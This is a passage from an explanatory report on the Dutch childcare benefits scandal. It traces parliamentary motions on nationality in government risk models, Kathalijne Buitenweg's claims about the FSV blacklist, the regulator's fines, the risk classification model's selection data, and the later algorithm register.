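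The inquiry concentrated on how the harsh recovery policy arose and who had known about it, and treated algorithms and nationality as side issues. The detailed findings on nationality came from the AP's July 2020 report. Renske Leijten of the SP later complained that officials had blacked out the passages on nationality in almost all the documents they gave the committee (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een notaoverleg*, 2021). The inquiry report is therefore strong evidence of what happened to parents after officials suspected them, but much weaker evidence of how a model or a query had selected them.

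### The cabinet resigns

The cabinet promised each victim €30,000 but took several weeks to respond formally to the report. On 10 January 2021, GroenLinks leader Jesse Klaver said on the television programme *Buitenhof* that the whole cabinet should resign, and threatened a motion of no confidence if it did not. According to NL Times' *GroenLinks wants cabinet to resign following childcare subsidy scandal*, Klaver said the government had destroyed the lives of 20,000 families and that the affair was too large for one minister to take the blame. He also attributed it to years of damage to the welfare state, but his reasons did not include risk models.

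The SP and the PVV had already said they would support a no-confidence motion. Klaver's threat carried more weight because GroenLinks had often cooperated with the cabinet since it lost its majority, as DutchNews.nl's *GroenLinks leader Klaver calls for cabinet to resign over child benefit scandal* pointed out. Lodewijk Asscher, social affairs minister in the previous cabinet, stepped down as PvdA leader on 14 January. The Rutte III cabinet resigned the next day, before the House could vote on its future. Klaver added to the pressure, but the inquiry report had already made the cabinet's position difficult, and an election was only two months away.

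Buitenweg is not known to have given a speech or submitted a motion about the inquiry report or the resignation.

### The Klaver motion on nationality and algorithms

The House debated the report and the resignation on 19 January. In a motion that day, Klaver and colleagues asked the government to exclude nationality, ethnicity and birthplace from all its risk models, profiles, selection systems and blacklists, and to make sure that self-learning algorithms did not use them either. They also asked for a register of government algorithms, listing the purpose of each and the datasets behind it, so that everyone could help watch for discrimination.

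The signatories recognised that removing nationality would not be enough, because a profile built on birthplace, postcode or IP address could also discriminate. The tax authority's search for Ghanaian applicants, for example, had begun with a single IP address. But the motion banned only one of these proxies, birthplace. Officials could still use postcodes and IP addresses, and the public would have to use the register to spot any discrimination.

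A list of datasets could have revealed that the benefits office used citizenship in its risk classification model. It would not have shown how much a "no" on citizenship raised a family's score or which families were ranked highest. In 2018, Verhoeven, Buitenweg and Van Nispen had gone further by asking for the source code of important algorithms, or for a discrimination audit where the code had to stay secret.

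A complete ban would also make auditing difficult, because an auditor who wants to find out whether a postcode works as a proxy for nationality or origin needs to know the nationality or origin of the people a model selects. The data-sharing bill allowed developers to process sensitive data for this kind of purpose, which Van Nispen had likened to fighting fire with fire. Klaver's motion can be read as allowing a separate test outside the model, but the signatories did not say so explicitly.

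Klaver signed with Farid Azarkan (DENK), Rob Jetten (D66), Lilianne Ploumen (PvdA), Esther Ouwehand (PvdD), Corrie van Brenk (50PLUS), Lilian Marijnissen (SP) and the independent MP Femke Merel van Kooten-Arissen. Buitenweg did not sign the demand to ban nationality from all risk models, though GroenLinks voted for it. Her own proposals of the previous month had dealt with traceability, explanation and discrimination in general.

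The House adopted Klaver's motion on 26 January, with only the PVV and FvD against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*. In the same series of votes, it rejected a motion by Azarkan and Van Kooten-Arissen to ban nationality and ethnicity from risk profiling in law enforcement. The VVD, CDA, ChristenUnie and SGP supported Klaver's motion but opposed the other. Their votes seem inconsistent, because Klaver's motion covered every risk model in government, including those of the police. The voting list described it only as a motion to set up an algorithm register, and some parties may have seen it mainly that way.

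The House also rejected Ouwehand's request to withdraw the data-sharing bill. The PvdA and 50PLUS, which had voted for the bill in December, now voted to withdraw it.

### The case for using nationality

On 1 February the finance committee discussed fraud detection and the tax authority's use of second nationality. Bart Snels spoke for GroenLinks, and Buitenweg was not present. Snels said that the government's response to the January motions was general and that discriminatory variables had to be removed from risk models as soon as possible. He also pointed out that customs had used a copy of an old database containing second nationalities for years after the tax authority should have deleted it.

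The PVV wanted to move in the opposite direction. Its MP Léon de Jong condemned the injustice to parents but said the government must deal severely with real fraudsters. In *Motie van de leden De Jong en Wilders*, De Jong and Wilders (2021) asked for the population register to record multiple nationalities again. The tax authority, municipalities and the benefits agency UWV could then use nationality as a risk indicator, but only where fraud had proved to be over-represented within a particular nationality.

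Because of that condition, the proposal is more than a call to suspect all foreigners. If one group commits a certain kind of fraud more often than others, checks on its members are more likely to find that fraud. The tax authority had used a related argument to defend its group investigations, but the AP found no support for it.

Even when a nationality really is over-represented among fraudsters, checking everyone who holds it can burden many honest people and miss most of the fraud. In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 applicants hold a particular nationality, and 2% of them commit fraud, compared with 1% of the other 98,000. The group contains 40 fraudsters and the rest 980. If officials check everyone in the group, they investigate 1,960 honest people and still miss 96% of the fraudsters. They would also need random checks to measure the difference in fraud rates fairly.

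The House rejected the motion on 9 February, with only the PVV, SGP and FvD in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Fraudeopsporing en gebruik van tweede nationaliteit door de Belastingdienst*. It also rejected the opposite proposal, by Azarkan and D66's Steven van Weyenberg, for an immediate ban on any direct or indirect use of nationality or ethnicity in law-enforcement profiling. They argued that even a real over-representation could never justify treating people differently. GroenLinks voted for the ban, but the VVD, CDA and ChristenUnie opposed it.

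## 2021 to 2026: Buitenweg's claims about blacklists and nationality, and what later findings show

Buitenweg made her most direct statements about the tax authority in *Datamacht en tegenkracht* ("Data power and countervailing force"), a book published in 2021, the year she left parliament. Buitenweg (2021) wrote that 180,000 people had turned out to be on a tax authority blacklist of possible fraudsters, and that it was unclear why they were on it. She added that the system had marked people with a second nationality as a risk as a group, so they were treated differently from people with only Dutch nationality.

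Both statements are in the introduction, as examples of the dark side of collecting data. Buitenweg did not mention childcare benefit or parents there. Her second chapter, on the "predicting government", is subtitled "The automation of social inequality". By her own summary, governments often use predictive profiles to reduce social divisions but risk deepening them. She has given no known interview about the book's claims on the tax authority.

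The book also argues against leaving citizens to protect their own data. An organisation can combine information about many people into a standard and measure everyone against it, including those who never supplied any data. The benefits office did something similar when it trained its risk classification model on some parents' files and then scored all applicants.

### The speech to government lawyers

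In autumn 2021 Buitenweg opened the academic year at the academies that train government lawyers and legislative drafters. In her speech, *Waarom opkomen voor privacy moed vergt* ("Why standing up for privacy takes courage"), she argued that governments trust technology too much (Buitenweg, 2021). She accepted that profiling sometimes rightly draws attention to people whom officials had overlooked, but said that it usually delivered less than officials hoped and that they tended to respond by collecting more data. The municipality of Zaanstad, for example, had failed to predict domestic violence any better with big data.

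Her main example was a system that the municipality of Dordrecht reportedly used to predict which pupils would drop out of school. It weighed thirteen variables, including the school's postcode. A truancy officer would visit a flagged pupil even after a single missed lesson, while a pupil who wasn't flagged got a letter, even for skipping school more often. An official said that the system sometimes flagged pupils who had never missed a day, and staff visited them anyway without really knowing why.

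Buitenweg thought professionals found it hard to depart from a score because they doubted their own judgement and their managers trusted the computer. Following the score protects them from the blame they would face if they ignored it and things went wrong. She wanted governments to invest in staff and their expertise as well as in technology.

This argument only partly fits the childcare benefit checks. The staff who reviewed files selected by the risk classification model did not see the score, so they could not defer to it. Other teams did receive scores, including a team that assessed signals of abuse and helped start group fraud investigations. Buitenweg's warning applies better to them, although there is no direct evidence of how much weight they gave the scores.

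She also warned that decisions based on data can repeat past inequality. In an American case she took from Virginia Eubanks, an agency tried to predict child abuse using data on families who had applied for financial support. The algorithm treated low income as a sign of abuse, and victims in wealthier families went unnoticed for a long time. Amazon had a similar problem when a recruitment algorithm it had trained on past applications learned to exclude women.

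Near the end, Buitenweg warned of institutional discrimination. She said that if people come to the government's attention more often because of certain traits or membership of a group, this feeds inequality and distrust and makes them feel less free and less safe. She discussed SyRI and the data-sharing bill but did not name the childcare benefits scandal.

By then Buitenweg was in the advisory division of the Council of State, not the judicial division that had ruled on parents' appeals. *Opnieuw een politicus of een meer neutrale figuur* (Wynia's Week) lists her among the former politicians in the advisory division and criticises combining advice and judging in one body. The advisory division had about fifteen members and the judicial division more than fifty, according to the Raad van State (2022), and the law allows at most ten people to work in both. Buitenweg joined more than a year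 after the benefits office had stopped applying the rules strictly. She has made no known public comment on the later findings about the tax authority.

### The number of people on the blacklist

Buitenweg's figure of 180,000 was too low. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found in October 2021 that the FSV contained about half a million signals from 2000 to 2020, concerning at least 244,273 people. The FSV also covered some 30,000 businesses.

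She was largely right that people could be on the list without a clear reason. When an investigation found no fraud, staff often failed to note this, so the suspicion stayed on file. An entry was usually based on some signal, but the signal could be old, unproven or already refuted.

The list influenced checks and payment arrangements, and staff also consulted it when they built risk models and when they decided whether to fine people who owed tax or benefit money. One signal could therefore affect several later decisions.

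In April 2022 the AP fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the FSV. *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a notice from the EDPB, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists six violations. The largest fine, €1 million, was for having no legal basis. The FSV's purpose was too vague (€750,000), its information was wrong or outdated (€750,000), and the tax authority kept that information too long (€250,000) and secured it poorly (€500,000). The tax authority also waited more than a year before asking its internal privacy supervisor for advice (€450,000).

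None of the six fines was specifically for discrimination, though the AP referred to a discriminatory way of working when it explained the total. The earlier fine of €2.75 million, for the benefits office's use of nationality, is stronger evidence for Buitenweg's second claim.

### Second nationality

That claim is harder to defend as she worded it, because no single system is known to have marked everyone with a second nationality as a risk. The risk classification model distinguished only between people with and without Dutch nationality. In *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Azarkan and Van Rij, 2022), Marnix van Rij, the state secretary for tax, told Farid Azarkan of DENK that the FSV had no field for a first or second nationality. About 1% of the benefits office's FSV entries contained a nationality-related remark in the free text.

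The second nationality of Dutch citizens did appear in the searches that staff ran for group fraud investigations, which the AP found discriminatory. Reviewers could also see it in the system that processed benefits. Van Rij denied that they had selected people on that basis and pointed out that the AP had not found that they did. The searches for all Ghanaian and all Bulgarian applicants come closest to what Buitenweg described, since the office retrieved their data simply because of their nationality.

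The evidence therefore supports her claim that data about second nationality were treated unequally, but does not show that every Dutch citizen with a second nationality became a suspect because of it.

Rafaela, Semedo and colleagues (2022) made the same claim more strongly in *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms*, telling the European Commission that the algorithms had used dual nationality and foreign-sounding names to flag potential fraud. These members of the European Parliament appear to have conflated several practices. Surnames ending in "-ic" did appear in a manual for tax officials, but as an example of a pattern in income tax returns with high deductions for medicines. Neither surnames nor dual nationality was an indicator in the risk classification model.

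### Who the model selected

The ministry sent parliament a fuller analysis of the model in April 2022. Between 2014 and 2019, staff manually checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected, some more than once. Of the roughly 92,000 checks, 26,000 concerned childcare benefit and 66,000 housing benefit. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compares the people selected from 2015 onwards with everyone receiving the same benefit.

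| Characteristic | Childcare benefit: selected | Childcare benefit: all | Housing benefit: selected | Housing benefit: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% | 69% | 93% |
| Average annual income | €14,948 (applicant) | €38,485 (applicant) | €8,971 (household) | €16,036 (household) |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% | Not given | Not given |
| Median time since activation of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

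People without Dutch nationality made up 4% of childcare benefit recipients but 21% of those selected, so they were roughly six times as likely to be selected as Dutch citizens ((21/4) ÷ (79/96) ≈ 6.4). The difference cannot all be attributed to the citizenship indicator, because income, family type and hours of care also affected the score.

The officials said in their analysis that they could not isolate the effect of any one indicator because the weights changed over time and the indicators influenced each other. They also said that a selected person would probably still have been in the highest risk group if one characteristic had been different. That may be true of many people, but it is difficult to know how many without measuring each indicator's effect.

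The office removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare benefit model in October 2018. Yet in one month of 2019, 21.2% of the thousand highest-scoring applicants had no Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the others. This gap was about the same as the average for the whole period, so removing the indicator did not eliminate it.

The age of the citizen service number may help explain this. The office used that indicator for both benefits, according to its own privacy assessment, to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. This made it a fairly obvious proxy for migration. The model contained no indicator of where someone lived, so postcode, Buitenweg's usual concern, was not involved.

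The evidence on income also fits her argument about old inequality. Selected parents earned on average less than 40% as much as all recipients. The essay *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire* compares the model to a fish trap because staff retrained it on its own results and it focused increasingly on low incomes. The ministry's averages confirm this focus, part of which followed from the design of the benefit, but they cannot show that it increased over time.

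In her book, Buitenweg also warned of "function creep", the use of information for purposes other than the original one, such as police later using speed cameras to find stolen cars. In 2022, after questions from the media, the ministry acknowledged that the benefits office had done this with its risk scores. Staff used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. When the Financial Expertise Centre, one of the partnerships in the data-sharing bill, passed on a name in connection with terrorist financing, staff also used the score to help decide whether to start their own investigation. Both practices continued until July 2020, with scores from late 2019.

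### Institutional racism and parents' backgrounds

In a letter of 30 May 2022, the Ministry of Finance acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority and the benefits office. Van Rij used the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' description of institutional racism as ingrained procedures and habits that disadvantage groups because of their descent, often indirectly and not necessarily intentionally. Atria's *Kathalijne Buitenweg* notes that Buitenweg became a member of the institute in 2012.

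For the tax authority, the admission concerned passages in manuals for staff who selected income tax returns. The accountancy firm PwC had found instructions in the manuals that, without any evidence, treated "nationalities with a striking spending pattern" as a fraud risk. PwC could not establish how far staff had followed these instructions. For the benefits office, the admission covered the citizenship indicator, the storage of second nationalities and the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud.

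Van Rij did not write that racism had caused the whole scandal, although Rafaela and colleagues told the European Commission that the government had called it the "root cause". He also declined to say in general whether officials had broken the ban on discrimination, which he thought depended on the facts of each case. The admission still supports Buitenweg's warning from the previous autumn, because she too had described institutional discrimination by its effect on groups.

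A month later, Statistics Netherlands published figures on 10,265 families whom the government had recognised as victims. About 70% had a migration background. According to the figures that Azarkan put to Van Rij, Caribbean Dutch people were 32 times as likely to be victims as Dutch people without a migration background. Surinamese Dutch people were 22 times as likely, Turkish Dutch people 8 times and Moroccan Dutch people 6 times.

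These figures undermine second nationality as the main explanation. As Azarkan pointed out, Caribbean Dutch people have no second nationality, and most Surinamese Dutch people have only a Dutch passport. The two groups with the highest ratios would have scored "yes" on the model's citizenship question.

Van Rij said nobody had analysed why some groups were affected more than others. He noted that the model had selected many single people and people on low incomes, and that several fraud investigations had involved childminding agencies whose owners or customers had one of these backgrounds. The ratios do not account for income or family type, so they do not measure discrimination by themselves.

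Van Rij also argued that the benefits office could not have profiled people by ethnicity because it had no data on ethnicity. This is unconvincing as a general defence, because an office can single out an ethnic group without recording ethnicity, for instance by investigating all the customers of a childminding agency that mainly serves that group.

### Selection, listing and recovery

The ministry has admitted that being selected by the model could delay payments, but it is much less clear how often selection led to financial ruin. In 2022 the benefits office checked 74,288 people selected by the model against its other records. It found that 4,477 of them (6%) were recognised victims and that it had entered 2,154 (3%) in the FSV.

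The 6% probably understates the risk to parents, because most of the model's checks concerned housing benefit and many parents were still waiting for the government to assess their claims as victims. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that the model alone caused the scandal. Parents could come under suspicion through a tip or a group investigation without a high score.

The AP has established that the FSV was unlawful and that innocent people suffered because of it. The total of 244,273 does not indicate how many people lost money or were refused a payment arrangement, because some entries concerned proven fraud and others may never have affected a decision.

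The benefits office's recovery rules, applied strictly until October 2019, are the best-documented cause of the large debts. According to figures Azarkan cited, two-thirds of the affected families already had more debts than assets when the demands arrived, and a fifth were on social assistance. The rules also affected the 30% of families without a migration background. Buitenweg's criticism of profiling helps explain why some parents were more likely to be checked, but it doesn't explain why parents who failed a check had to repay so much.

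A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, looked at fraud policy more broadly and linked these problems. It concluded that the fight against fraud in social security and benefits had violated the rights to private life and equal treatment. It also found that the benefits office had acted unlawfully and that administrative judges had sided with the office too easily.

### The algorithm register and the RAM

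The register that the House had requested through Klaver's motion opened in December 2022. Its entries describe an algorithm's purpose, its data and how staff are involved in the decision. Public bodies write the entries themselves, and no law required them to take part when the register opened.

It did not quickly give MPs the overview they wanted. In March 2024 the MP Folkert Idsinga asked for a list of algorithms from all ministries. The government postponed its answer that July. The letter announcing the delay was on the agenda of a debate in January 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025). A complete register would have made the request much easier to answer.

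The tax authority had already found many risk lists outside its official systems. In October 2020 it asked staff to search their mailboxes, personal folders and shared workspaces for lists containing nationality or signals of fraud. The Ministerie van Financiën reported in May 2022 that staff had handed in more than 200 files, of which 119 met the criteria and 39 were rated high-risk. Three were named after Bulgarian nationality and one after Antilleans. By the time of the report, the tax authority had stopped using all but four.

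The same problem came up in 2025 with the Risk Analysis Model (RAM), another tax authority system, because staff had used it to make spreadsheets based on nationality. That July, the AP wrote a letter about the investigation into RAM and similar systems. A public description of a system may therefore not be enough, because it can describe the main system correctly and still leave out a spreadsheet that an employee makes with its data. To find such a spreadsheet, an auditor would have to examine the files staff use, much as Buitenweg had asked in 2020 for someone to look "under the bonnet".

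By March 2026 the tax authority still had no central overview of what it needed to do to comply with privacy law, according to *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP had interviewed 32 people and saw progress. In April 2025 the tax authority had set out who was responsible for what, and cooperation between its privacy staff had improved considerably. But employees still did not know who made the final decision when experts disagreed about the law, and legal advisers kept their own archives because there was no central one. The remaining work included checking existing applications and manuals, the kind of document in which PwC had found the passages on nationality.
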